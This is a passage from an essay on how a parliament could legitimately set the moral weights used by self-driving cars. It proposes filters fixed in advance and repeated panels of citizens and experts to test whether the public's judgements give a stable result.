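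Democracies already face the same problem in other areas. A parliament could pass a law setting the filter that separates prejudices from considered judgements before anyone sees the survey results, publish its reasons, and let the courts strike out anything that breaches constitutional rights. Setting the filter in advance matters most, because officials who choose it afterwards can dismiss any answer they dislike as bias. Parliament would also have to list the features that may not influence a car's decision, so that citizens could check whether it had excluded a prejudice or merely an opinion that ministers disliked.

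### Testing a complete procedure

Researchers have tested questions, voting rules and filters separately. To find out whether public judgements can support a defensible policy, they would need to run a whole procedure several times and check whether it gives the same result.

A government could recruit a dozen panels, each a random sample of the population, and ask each for a few numbers, such as how much weight a car should give a pedestrian's death relative to a passenger's and how much risk it may impose on someone who was not in danger. Carmakers would brief some panels, road-safety charities others, and a neutral body the rest. Half would read about lives saved and half about deaths. The researchers would poll everyone before the discussion, after it, and again a few months later, then combine the answers in several ways. A few panels of ethicists and engineers should go through the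 same process, because the public's answers need only be compared with those of the people who would otherwise decide.

If most panels wanted a pedestrian's death to count 1 to 1.5 times as much as a passenger's, regardless of who briefed them, a legislator could defend a figure in that range to people on both sides. If the answers ranged from 0.5 to 10 and depended on who gave the briefing, the procedure would mainly measure the organisers' influence. The panels might well agree on only some of the numbers, in which case a government could adopt those and leave the rest to an ordinary parliamentary vote, where everyone could see that it was making a choice.
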